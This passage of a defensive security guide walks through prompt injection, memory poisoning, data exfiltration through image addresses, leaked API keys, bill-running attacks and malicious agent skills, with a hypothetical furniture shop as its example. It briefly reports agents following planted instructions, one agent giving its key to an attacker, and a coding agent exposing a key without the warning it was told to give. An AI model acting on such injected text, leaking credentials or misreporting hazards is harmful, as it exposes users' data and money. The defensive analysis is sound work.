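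Copilot also has a defence meant to recognise planted instructions. Copilot refused when Cato's email gave a direct order, but complied when the email presented the same instruction as a routine business requirement for completing the employee's task. Cato found the flaws using AI agents that wrote and tested malicious emails on their own. If criminals can do the same, they will also find such wording more easily.

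### Instructions that stay in memory

Most of the attacks above affect only one answer. In *memory poisoning*, an application that saves notes from one conversation for use in the next also saves an attacker's instructions, so the attacker needs to get text in front of the application only once.

Varonis demonstrated this in Copilot as part of a set of flaws called CoSnitch. The attacker builds a web page with hidden instructions, and when the victim asks Copilot to summarise the page, the instructions are saved in the victim's permanent memory store. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* quotes Varonis's warning that the instructions survive password changes and even setting up the device again. These usual remedies for a break-in don't help because the attacker never had the password. Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft has since patched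 them. ZombieAgent could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory in a similar way.

The shop assistant stores nothing between conversations, so a planted review affects only the conversations that retrieve it. The staff-side agent has no feature called memory, but it saves its summaries. If the programmers let it read earlier summaries when the same customer writes again, an instruction it once copied into a summary will come back with every later enquiry from that customer, even if someone deletes the original form.

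### How much planted text there is

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for planted prompts in 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of such prompts, then checked the matches by grouping and hand inspection. They found 12,075 planted prompts on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), or about one in 87,000. Two search services that scan internet-connected machines supplied about 3,300 more, for a total of 15,387.

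Most of these prompts had nothing to do with theft:

| Purpose | Planted prompts |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt it | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Obtain a system prompt or secrets | 13 |

Some prompts count under more than one purpose, and another 2,632 had no clear purpose. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but website operators planted 78% of all the prompts on their own sites. The typical author seems to be a site owner who is annoyed at programs that copy the site and adds a line telling any AI to return random numbers. About 70% of the prompts were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

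The 13 attempts to obtain information mainly targeted customer-support agents. That is a tiny number, but the furniture shop runs one of these agents, and they often have access to customer data. Only 220 prompts, on 81 hosts, were in text such as comments and forum posts, the nearest equivalent of the shop's reviews.

The study probably undercounts serious attacks. Common Crawl holds public web pages, so it excludes the emails and submitted enquiry forms that EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used. Searching for known phrases also misses attacks worded like Cato's business requirement, which contains none of them. However, about half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials or news articles about prompt injection.

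Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the prompts they had found work by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. When a page arrived as plain text, smaller models followed the planted prompt up to 8% of the time. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, probably because the structure helped the models tell a stray command from the article. Most of these prompts were crude, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an attacker who has studied one particular application would succeed.

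### Planted payment requests and what they earned

Two security companies have found text that criminals almost certainly wrote. In 2026 Zscaler examined a web page that claimed to offer ready-made code for programmers. Text invisible to people gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for buying a licence key for about $3 in cryptocurrency. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the price was kept low to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts.

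Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 models. Four of them, about 15%, paid: two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. That rate applies only to agents with a payment tool, which most agents lack. The evidence of actual losses is even weaker. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. Even a matching payment would not have shown that an agent sent it, because the page also tried to cheat human programmers.

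Zscaler's other example was a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the copy legitimate, but both recognised it as fake when they had the real site to compare it with, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports. An application that checks a claim against a source its developer chose is harder to fool, at least with this kind of trick.

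In April 2026 another security company, Forcepoint, described ten planted prompts from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that some were almost harmless, such as one asking AI systems to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Others sought to delete files, obtain API keys or send $5,000 through PayPal. Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint took the exact sum and instructions in the PayPal prompt as a sign that its author meant it for immediate use. These details do show intent, but Forcepoint's findings include no victim who paid.

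There is good evidence that people plant prompts, and that some of them want money, but hardly any evidence that victims have lost money or data. This may be partly because victims don't notice. An attack like ShadowLeak might leave no trace in a company's own logs, and its staff might never connect a leak with an email that nobody remembers opening. The incident counts behind OWASP's list also miss attacks that nobody notices. But criminals also have cheaper and more familiar methods, such as the web break-ins of 2026, which cost about $50 each. They have little reason to work out how a particular company's agent behaves when they can exploit an ordinary flaw in the company's website.

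### Planted prompts from companies and investigators

At the start of December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro described an odd response from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company that hosted his servers. An AI agent had been querying his account through the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some queries began to return, instead of answers, 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. The text included a request for the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

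ZengLeiPro had sent none of this text and checked where it came from. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain, and that the text appeared only when a request included the tool's exact identifying string. One person ran these checks on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, published on 2 December, reports the company's explanation that a high rate of requests had triggered a security measure, and that it wanted the information to recognise malicious automation. The company promised to take such measures only on conclusive evidence of abuse, and to stop sending them as prompts.

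The explanation is incomplete, since ZengLeiPro could also get the text with a single request. There is no sign that any agent supplied the information. If one had, the user would have lost control of much the same data as in a theft, whatever the company's motives. An agent's instructions and the location of a firm's code can be confidential, and answering a question about a cloud bill didn't require sharing any of it.

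Investigators also plant prompts. In autumn 2026, researchers were tracking AI agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The researchers added invisible text to a website, describing a messaging service where agents could ask for help. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* reports that messages started to arrive on 7 October. One agent explained its assignment, then declined to reveal more about its system. Tencent, whose servers the agents ran on, said that the activity came from tests of outside models. The hidden text influenced agents that the researchers did not run, which none of the criminal cases above has established.

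The Alibaba case shows that untrusted content can include text from a company's real servers, sent through its official tool. Checking that the response was genuine would not have helped. The furniture shop would face the same risk if it connected its assistant to a courier's parcel-tracking service, because the model would read text written by the courier, or by someone who had broken into the courier's systems, alongside the customer's order.

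### One enquiry form at the furniture shop

A stranger could submit an enquiry about delivery times to the furniture shop and add a paragraph meant for any software that reads it. In ForcedLeak, such text had no effect until an employee asked about the lead. The shop's staff-side agent opens each form as it arrives, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee and can keep sending new versions.

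Even a low success rate is then enough. If one form in a hundred works, which is near the top of the range that Khodayari and colleagues measured for pages with their structure intact, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in 100 forms is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The true rate could be well below 1% for a good model, or far above it if the attacker tailors the text to a furniture shop's enquiries. The programmers can reduce attempts by limiting how many forms each visitor may submit, but an attacker with many internet addresses can get round that.

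If the planted text works, the amount an attacker can steal depends on which records the agent's password opens, and it opens every customer's. Suppose an image address can hold 2,000 characters, and a customer's name, email address and phone number take up 80. One image address can then carry the details of 25 customers, and a summary with four images can carry those of 100. The agent would have to open all 100 records first, which no honest enquiry requires, so the programmers could have their software raise an alarm whenever the agent opens more than, say, three records for one form.

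If the programmers block images on the summary page but keep links, the data still leaves when somebody clicks a link. If they allow only approved addresses, they have to keep checking who controls each one, as Salesforce found. Showing the summary as plain text avoids both problems, and the staff lose very little.

The programmers should also check what is already in their database. After ForcedLeak, Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions, because a fix doesn't remove text that someone planted earlier. The shop can search its old forms, reviews and delivery notes for phrases common in such attacks, but this will flag some innocent customers and miss any carefully worded attack. The programmers can test the application more directly by submitting a form with a harmless instruction, such as to end the summary with a particular word, and seeing whether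 that word appears on the staff page.

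## Attacks on keys, usage bills and added software

The furniture shop could handle every message, review and enquiry form safely and still lose a lot of money. Anyone who steals its API key can use the model without opening the chat window. An attacker can also run up a huge bill by flooding the assistant with harmless questions. A malicious add-on or an ordinary flaw in the website can give an outsider more control than a planted review could.

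### Where keys leak

Only the shop's server needs the key to the model provider, but many companies accidentally send theirs to every visitor's browser. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about ten million websites for working credentials to 14 services and found 1,748, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 sites.

Most of the credentials were in JavaScript, code that a site sends to the browser. Developers usually write this code in many files, and a build tool combines them into one *bundle* for publication. A wrong setting can make the tool copy a key into the bundle. A search of the developers' own files can miss this leak because the key appears only in the published version. The shop's programmers should therefore search the code that a visitor's browser receives.

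A doctor building a medical app with an AI coding agent reports in *Security post-mortem & suggestion* that the agent put a Gemini key into browser code without warning, although the doctor had told it to flag unsafe practices. Somebody copied the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges.

Developers also publish keys along with their code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 1,275,105 credentials for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. It also found 24,008 credentials of various kinds in MCP configuration files, probably because people copy a sample file and paste their own keys into it. Discussing GitGuardian's 2024 figures, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such counts don't show that a credential worked or that anyone abused it. The caution is reasonable, since only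 181 of the 1,037 OpenAI keys that Demir and colleagues detected were still live.

A harmless key can become dangerous later. For over a decade Google told developers that its API keys, such as those for showing a map, were safe to put in a web page. Joe Leon of Truffle Security explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when a developer turned on Gemini in a Google Cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted keys could use Gemini too. Google sent no warning. Leon found 2,863 live keys of this kind on public web pages. A stranger could use one to read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, run up the bill or exhaust the quota. Google began restricting the exposed keys in December 2025. The furniture shop could have this problem without making any obvious mistake, if its website shows a map to the showroom and one of the programmers once tried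 out Gemini in the same project.

The $600,000 theft from METR began on a personal cloud server where a researcher was running agents behind a Google login (METR, 2026). A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently turned off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its key and got it. A better-trained model might have refused the request, but a working login would have prevented the attacker from making it.

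### Limiting what a stolen key costs

Many stolen keys end up in *transfer stations*, services that resell cheap model access by passing their customers' requests through other people's accounts. Unit 42 has handled cases in which criminals connected an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before the owner stopped them. IBM's *LLMjacking* describes a small startup that usually paid $180 a month and was billed $82,000 for two days of use.

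METR took three weeks to notice its theft because its staff were used to enormous model use and odd error messages, and the model's developer had given it free credits, so there was no growing bill. The furniture shop's use is small and regular, so an alert at twice its normal daily spending should catch a similar theft within a day. A more patient thief might avoid the alert by spending a little on each of several stolen keys. Help Net Security reports that one hacking tool, MONST3R-AI, lets its buyer paste in several stolen keys and set a budget.

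An alert is also useless if it arrives at night and nobody reads it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts, which only send a notification, and hard monthly limits, which make further requests fail. A customer can set either kind for the whole organisation or for a single project. The developer who wrote *Should all users have hard spending caps?* could not set a hard limit when a former colleague abused a key. The account cost about $200 a month to run, but OpenAI allowed it to spend $200,000.

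PPC Land reports that Google's project spending caps take effect about ten minutes late and that the customer pays for the overrun. At the startup's average pace, ten minutes would have cost a tolerable $285 or so, but some thieves are much faster. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests through a hijacked cloud account in two minutes before the service's speed limits slowed them.

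A spending limit protects the shop only while the thief can't change it. Unit 42 has found that criminals who get into a developer's account may create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts. The shop should let only one or two people change the limits, and require a second login step from them.

Each application should also have its own project and key. If the assistant's key leaks, a cap on that project limits the loss and leaves the staff-side agent running. Keys to other services should be separate too. Demir and colleagues found 277 working keys for Stripe, a payment company. A thief with the key behind the shop's refund tool might be able to send refunds directly, bypassing the £50 limit in the shop's code.

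Security guides usually recommend *rotation*, which means replacing keys regularly so that old copies stop working. Rotation wouldn't have helped METR much, because the attacker had also arranged lasting access to the server and could have read each new key there. Unit 42 also recommends network boundaries. Where the provider offers them, they stop a copied key from working outside the company's own machines.

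Once a key has leaked, the shop has to cancel it, because copies may survive in archives even after the key is deleted from the page. When Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the sites they had found, about half of the exposed credentials disappeared from the pages within two weeks, but the owners had cancelled only about a quarter of them. Anthropic automatically deactivates any Claude key that GitHub finds in a public code repository, but this doesn't cover keys in a website's bundle.

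Keys should stay out of the context too. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* argues for a separate program that stores the credentials and carries out the actions that need them, so the model never sees a key. Keys can get into the context by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that some tools print credentials in their output, which then goes to the model, and that existing scanners don't check that output. A programmer debugging the order lookup could easily cause this by making it print its settings.

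### Running up the bill through the chat window

The shop pays whenever anyone talks to its assistant, so an attacker doesn't need a key to cost it money. Some people, like the users of ChipotlAI Max, want free work. Others want to hurt the company by running up its bill, which CrowdStrike calls *cost harvesting*. According to Shivam, this was the most common technique for causing damage in the attacks on AI systems that CrowdStrike observed between July 2025 and June 2026. The attackers CrowdStrike describes had taken over a company's account, but an attacker can do the same thing more slowly through a public chat window.

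Providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about four characters long in English. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its model GPT-6.2 Sol. Suppose an ordinary conversation with the shop assistant takes six requests to the model, and that each one reads 4,000 tokens and writes 250. The 4,000 tokens are plausible because an average web page is about 2,500, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the system prompt and conversation come on top. One conversation then costs:

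6 × (4,000 × $2 + 250 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.063

The shop's 20,000 conversations a month use 480 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens, which cost $1,260, or $42 a day. A discount for text the model has recently processed would lower this somewhat.

Now suppose a program holds ten conversations at once and sends a request in each every ten seconds, so the shop pays for one request per second. The program pastes in long documents and asks for long answers, so each request uses 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Each request costs $0.12, which adds up to $10,368 per day.

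| Situation | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | $42 | $1,260 |
| Ordinary use and abuse, no caps | $10,410 | $312,300 |
| The same, with a cap of $0.25 per conversation | Up to $10,410 | Up to $312,300 |
| The same, with a cap of $0.25 per conversation and $100 per day | $100 | $3,000 |

The cap per conversation is about four times the ordinary cost, so few customers would reach it. It cuts off an abusive conversation after about two requests, which makes the chat useless as a free coding tool. But the attacker's program can open a new conversation every two seconds, so this cap alone doesn't limit the bill. As with the enquiry form, a limit per visitor would only slow the attacker down.

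The daily cap limits the bill but can cause an outage. If the program starts at midnight, it uses up the $100 in about 14 minutes, and customers have no assistant for the rest of the day. The shop could reserve most of the budget for customers who have logged in and show everyone else the enquiry form when the remainder runs out. It could also limit the length of messages and answers. With a limit of 10,000 tokens read and 500 written per request, the most expensive request would cost $0.025 instead of $0.12, and the attacker would need nearly five times as many requests to use up the same budget.

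OpenAI's limits are monthly, so the shop has to build the other two caps into its own server. If the shop had only a monthly limit of $2,000, an attack on the first of the month would use it up in under five hours, and the assistant would stay offline until somebody raised the limit or the next month began. The monthly limit is still worth setting because, unlike the shop's own caps, it also applies to a stolen key.

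The provider's rate limits might stop such an attack earlier, since a small account may not be allowed three million tokens a minute. A cheaper model would also reduce the bill. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, one-twentieth of the price above, so the uncapped attack would cost $518 a day. The programmers would have to test whether the cheaper model gives away more refunds.

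If a program ran unnoticed for a weekend, the shop would lose about $20,700, or roughly £16,600. If that happened once in five years, the loss would average £3,300 a year, which puts this attack slightly above undeserved refunds in the shop's ranking of threats. With the daily cap, the same weekend would cost less than $120 more than usual. The cap takes an afternoon to set up, and few of the shop's other fixes would save as much for the same effort.

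### Skills, tool servers and plugins

A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability. A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to a model, usually through MCP. Installing either one lets its author put text in the model's context, and any code may run with the application's own access. A malicious skill may therefore do harm even if the model ignores its instructions, unlike a planted review, which works only if the model obeys it.

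The security company ESET examined nearly 900,000 skills in public repositories between December 2025 and May 2026. In that time, the number it considered suspicious grew from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). The malicious skills could steal data, download malware, override the user's instructions or subtly change how the agent behaved. *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) dates the fivefold rise in malicious skills to the three months from March to May.

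By these figures, about one in 300 skills was malicious and about one in 36 was suspicious. Part of the growth may only reflect an increase in the number of skills available to scan, but that would probably have raised both counts by a similar factor, and the malicious count grew twice as fast as the suspicious one. The figures do not show how many people installed any of these skills, and ESET sells protection against them.

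*Technical Report* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, found that 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue. This is far above ESET's share of malicious skills, but critical issues can also come from carelessness, and a badly written skill can leak a key as effectively as a malicious one. At least eight skills that the researchers had manually confirmed as malicious were still available on the marketplace ClawHub when the study was published.

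Reading a skill before installing it may not be enough, because its author can change it later. ESET describes a skill called CreditClawAI that gives an agent a credit card with a spending allowance, and warns that the author could redirect the purchases at any time. Another skill uses the user's Gemini key to rate the quality of videos, and an update could make it send the key to its author. The safest course is to keep a private copy of a checked version and treat every update as new software.

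A familiar name doesn't guarantee that a package is genuine either. Criminals in the FakeGit campaign created roughly 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware, according to Help Net Security, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. One copied the name of a product from the software company Docker.

Some unwanted skills may be meant only to sell something. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (November 2026) warned of hidden instructions that change how a company's agent behaves and may put sensitive data at risk. For example, a bundle of skills might add a line to an agent's standing instructions telling the agent to recommend the author's paid service. An antivirus program could easily miss the line because it contains no code, and unlike a planted review, the line would affect every conversation. Criminals use a similar method on their own agents. Check Point Research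 (2026) found that they now plant a configuration file that the agent loads and trusts, which keeps a jailbreak working across sessions.

Attackers can also get in through ordinary software packages. KPMG consultants cite the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used package that passes an application's requests to model providers. Such a package is an attractive target because it handles its users' provider keys. Unit 42 recommends sending all model traffic through a central gateway, which makes unusual spending easier to see. But a gateway also puts a company's keys in one program, so the company has to protect that program better than any of the applications behind it.

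VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, has built an automated check for skills. It looks at whether a skill downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour. The shop's programmers could check for the same things by hand. They could also avoid public skills altogether, because the staff-side agent only has to read a form, look up a customer and write a summary.

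### Ordinary flaws around the model

An AI application also has a login, a database and a web server, and all of them can have the flaws long found in such software. OWASP's list for language model applications has no entry for a missing login. OWASP covers that in its older list for websites, which ranks broken access control first. A developer who works only from the AI list could therefore protect an application against prompt attacks and leave its database open to everyone.

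Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, exposed the key to its database soon after its launch in January 2026. The Biggish's *Moltbook's database exposed 1.5M API keys* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found the key in the code that the site sent to browsers. The database did not require a login, so anyone could read and change everything in it, including 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

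The ability to change the data may have been the more dangerous part. Agents on Moltbook read one another's posts, so an attacker could have added instructions to popular posts and used an ordinary database flaw for indirect prompt injection against many other people's agents.

METR had a near miss in May 2026. A public page for viewing records of its AI tests also let visitors send read-only queries to a database. The queries were supposed to reach only public data, but a bug also exposed unpublished results. METR had also stored some sensitive model output in that database by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug and received a reward. In the same weeks, criminals were using AI agents to probe METR's systems and tried this page in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems.

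The furniture shop's database holds conversations as well as orders, because storing conversations on the server prevents customers from forging them. At 20,000 a month, it accumulates 240,000 conversations a year, with addresses, complaints and anything else customers mentioned. If the shop deletes each conversation after 90 days, a thief finds about 60,000.

An attacker who can write to the database could do more lasting damage. If the shop stores its system prompt there so that staff can edit it without a programmer, the attacker could change the refund policy for every customer. Filters on the chat window would not detect the change, and the model would probably apply the new policy because it is trained to follow the system prompt. The attacker could also add a promise of a refund to a stored conversation and then continue that conversation as the customer.

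The programmers can prevent most of this with old methods. They should use parameterised queries everywhere and keep the system prompt in the application's code, where a change needs a second person's approval. The chat server's database account should be able to add messages but not alter old ones.

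## Instructions, trained resistance and filters

Even with safe keys, spending caps and a locked database, a customer's arguments or instructions in a review can still deceive the assistant. To make the model harder to deceive, the furniture shop's programmers can write stricter instructions, mark text written by strangers, pick a model whose provider trained it to rank instructions by source, put filters before and after the model, or narrow its job. All of these can lower the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. None reliably lowers it to zero, and most make the assistant slower, more expensive or less helpful to honest customers.

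### Stricter system prompts

A *hardened* system prompt adds rules about attacks to the description of the assistant's job. It can list things the assistant must never do, describe tricks to expect, and state that customer reviews are information and never instructions. Developers usually start with a hardened prompt because it takes an hour to write.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) measured how much this helps. In the test, a conventional program checked a logical formula and a language model reported the verdict in words, while planted text tried to make the model report the wrong one. The attacks worked 61% of the time against an ordinary prompt and 14% of the time against a prompt stating that the formula and its notes were untrusted and that the program's verdict was authoritative. The researchers then rewrote the attacks to target the new prompt, and the best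 version worked 43% of the time.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested several defences against longer attacks. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second model attack it with ten messages per round, for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the attacking model kept its five best messages and rewrote them. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

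| Defence | Messages sent before a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching and a classifier on the user's messages | About 390 |
| Rules such as never revealing credentials | About 490 |
| Tags around the user's text | About 840 |
| Numbered priorities, with the system prompt on top | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| A check on the answer in ordinary code | No leak in 5,000 |

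Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences, and the paper recommends the company's product. The order of the five defences that broke could also change in another run. But a program can easily send a few hundred messages, and the messages that succeeded were ordinary requests for help with a plausible programming task that needed the system prompt as its input.

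A longer prompt also costs money, because the model processes it again with every request. At $2 per million tokens, 1,000 extra tokens in each of the shop assistant's 120,000 monthly requests add $240 to a bill of $1,260. As the tests of chatbot plugins showed, strict rules do little against a request that falls within the assistant's job, such as a refund.

### Marking untrusted content

In *spotlighting*, a technique from 2024, the developer's software marks text from outside sources before the model reads it, so that the model can tell which text it is. *RAISED* (2026) describes a common version, in which the software wraps every tool result in a pair of special symbols and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between them. A related method, *sandwiching*, repeats the user's task after each tool result, so that the last thing the model reads is a legitimate request.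 This lengthens the context with every tool call. The defences in *INFUSE* (2026) also include a marker that names the source of the text, such as a file, and a step in which a model paraphrases outside text before the agent sees it.

These methods work best on attacks that are easy to recognize. According to *PARSE* (2026), spotlighting adds no overhead and is effective against obvious commands, but gives the model no signal when the planted text mimics the surrounding document. For example, a review that states a false refund policy in the tone of a help page contains no command for the model to ignore. Paraphrasing removes an attacker's commanding tone, but it also rewrites legitimate text that sounds authoritative, such as a returns policy, whose exact wording matters.

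*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that marking alone guarantees nothing. The proof assumes only that marking keeps different texts different, which is necessary for the model to read them. For any way a model could react to unmarked text, some possible model would react the same way to the marked version. If one model would leak data after reading a planted command, another would leak it after reading the same command inside the marks. An application is safe if its model never obeys marked text, but no analysis of the application can establish that the model behaves this way.

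The proof concerns the worst possible model, so developers still have to measure how real ones behave. Providers train models to give tool results the least authority, so a developer might present untrusted text as a tool result to limit its influence. Gros and Gleave (2026), of the non-profit FAR.AI, tested this in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They had seven models grade other models' answers while an automated attacker searched for text that would win an undeserved good grade. Presenting the text as a tool result made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

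A plain warning sometimes worked much better. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, attacks succeeded 43% of the time with the answer in an ordinary user message, but only 2% of the time when the system prompt also said that the answer was untrusted and might be manipulative. With both the warning and the disguise, the rate was 63%. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to treat tool results as facts, and many of the successful attacks included a claim that the answer had already been verified. The warning lowered the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 57% to 52%, and on another grading task attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly more often with it.

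This result need not conflict with the plugin study, which found that planted reviews did less harm as tool results than as text appended to the system prompt. Gros and Gleave compared tool results with user messages. The programmers have to test on their own model whether the shop's reviews belong in a user message or a tool result.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Providers try to train models to follow the ranking of roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-5-Mini. Each exercise starts with a simple rule in a high-ranking message, such as never to use a certain word. A second model then writes a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tries it out, and revises it. GPT-5-Mini answers the final version, and a short program checks whether the answer obeys the rule and assigns the reward.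 The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer means the model followed the wrong instruction rather than lacked the skill.

A model could get a perfect score in such exercises by refusing everything. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. In a version trained without these requests, the average score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

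To test the result, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of system and task, shared by those who succeeded. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked.

| System | Tasks on which an attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| The same model after the training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
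| The trained model with a second model checking its answers | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The improvement came with a small loss in conversation quality. On a private set of realistic questions, the model's share of wins against an older model fell from 71 to 66%, while its scores on hard science questions did not change. Resistance to planted instructions rose from 44 to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks, but only from 88 to 91% on the public test CyberSecEval 2. When the researchers trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily during training.

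A shop that rents its model can't do this training itself. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) says that developers need access to the model's internals to use the method, and that a similar scheme with special markers depends on training the model to respect them. In practice, the shop gets trained resistance by choosing a model that already has it. Even then, the ranking of instructions can fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can internally give a user's request more weight than a conflicting instruction that ranks higher. Other researchers similarly found that models identify text more by its style than by its label.

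Old precautions can also become harmful when a model improves. Guo and colleagues tried sandwiching and a system prompt that explained the ranking, among other additions. Most helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but on the trained version they helped little, reduced quality more, and in some cases weakened resistance. When the shop upgrades its model, the programmers should test the assistant both with all its old precautions in place and with each one removed.

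### Filters on input and output

A filter is a separate program that inspects text on its way to or from the model. The simplest ones look for forbidden phrases. Most commercial ones contain a *classifier*, a small model trained on examples to score how closely a text resembles an attack, and block any text that scores above a set threshold.

Such filters can do very well in ordinary tests and still block many harmless prompts that mention security or instructions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It raised a false alarm on 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it blocked about 31% of 872 harmless prompts, drawn from public collections, that mentioned security, system prompts or instructions. Moving the threshold hardly helped, because the classifier scored most prompts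 as either clearly safe or clearly malicious. None of the three classifiers they trained had a threshold that gave both an F1 of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on these prompts.

The researchers also tested classifiers that anyone can download, at their default settings. The harmless prompts in this table include 600 more that the researchers wrote to be difficult.

| Classifier | Attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts blocked |
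|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| Meta's PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 (the smallest version) | 42% | 18% |

Few people ask a furniture shop about system prompts, so the filter's false-alarm rate there should be much closer to 1% than to 31%. But customers sometimes write sentences that sound like attacks, such as asking the assistant to ignore their last message and use the old address. The programmers can estimate the rate by running a month of stored conversations through the filter before switching it on.

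Filters are weaker against planted text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which several commercial detectors failed on indirect attacks and standard tests overstated detector performance. *PARSE* adds that Llama Guard 4 cannot detect planted text that imitates legitimate professional writing.

A filter's delay matters as well as its accuracy. In 2024, Palit and Woods tested commercial and open-source filters on 500 prompts, 121 of them harmless. Lakera Guard caught 50% of the attacks, wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless prompts, and took 0.07 seconds. The open-source filter Rebuff caught 84% of the attacks but flagged 68% of the harmless prompts and took 29 seconds, longer than most customers would wait. Most of the filters did better on a public collection of attacks, possibly because their makers had trained them on it. The products have changed since, but this result is still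 a good reason to distrust a vendor's figures on public data.

Filtering output is easier when the exact text to block is known. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, ordinary code blocked any answer that contained a piece of the system prompt, and the researchers recorded no leaks in repeated runs totalling 15,000 attacks. However, they counted a leak only when the secret or a run of words from the prompt appeared verbatim in the answer. An answer that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak, so the perfect score is partly a result of how they measured leaks. The shop can use such a check for things that code can recognise, such as an API key or another customer's email address, but not for unwise promises.

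A second model can evaluate the meaning of text, as the monitor in the OpenAI test did, but this adds another request for every answer. If the second model is the same as the first, it may also be vulnerable to the same attacks.

### Putting a price on refusals

A filter that blocked everybody would stop every attack, so a figure for security means little without one for honest customers. Pfister and colleagues propose measuring both over whole *sessions*, meaning everything one person sends in a conversation:

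- The *attacker failure rate*, Q, is the share of attackers who never succeed, however many messages they send.
- The *session completion rate*, R, is the share of honest sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.
- *Developer utility*, V, combines them:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

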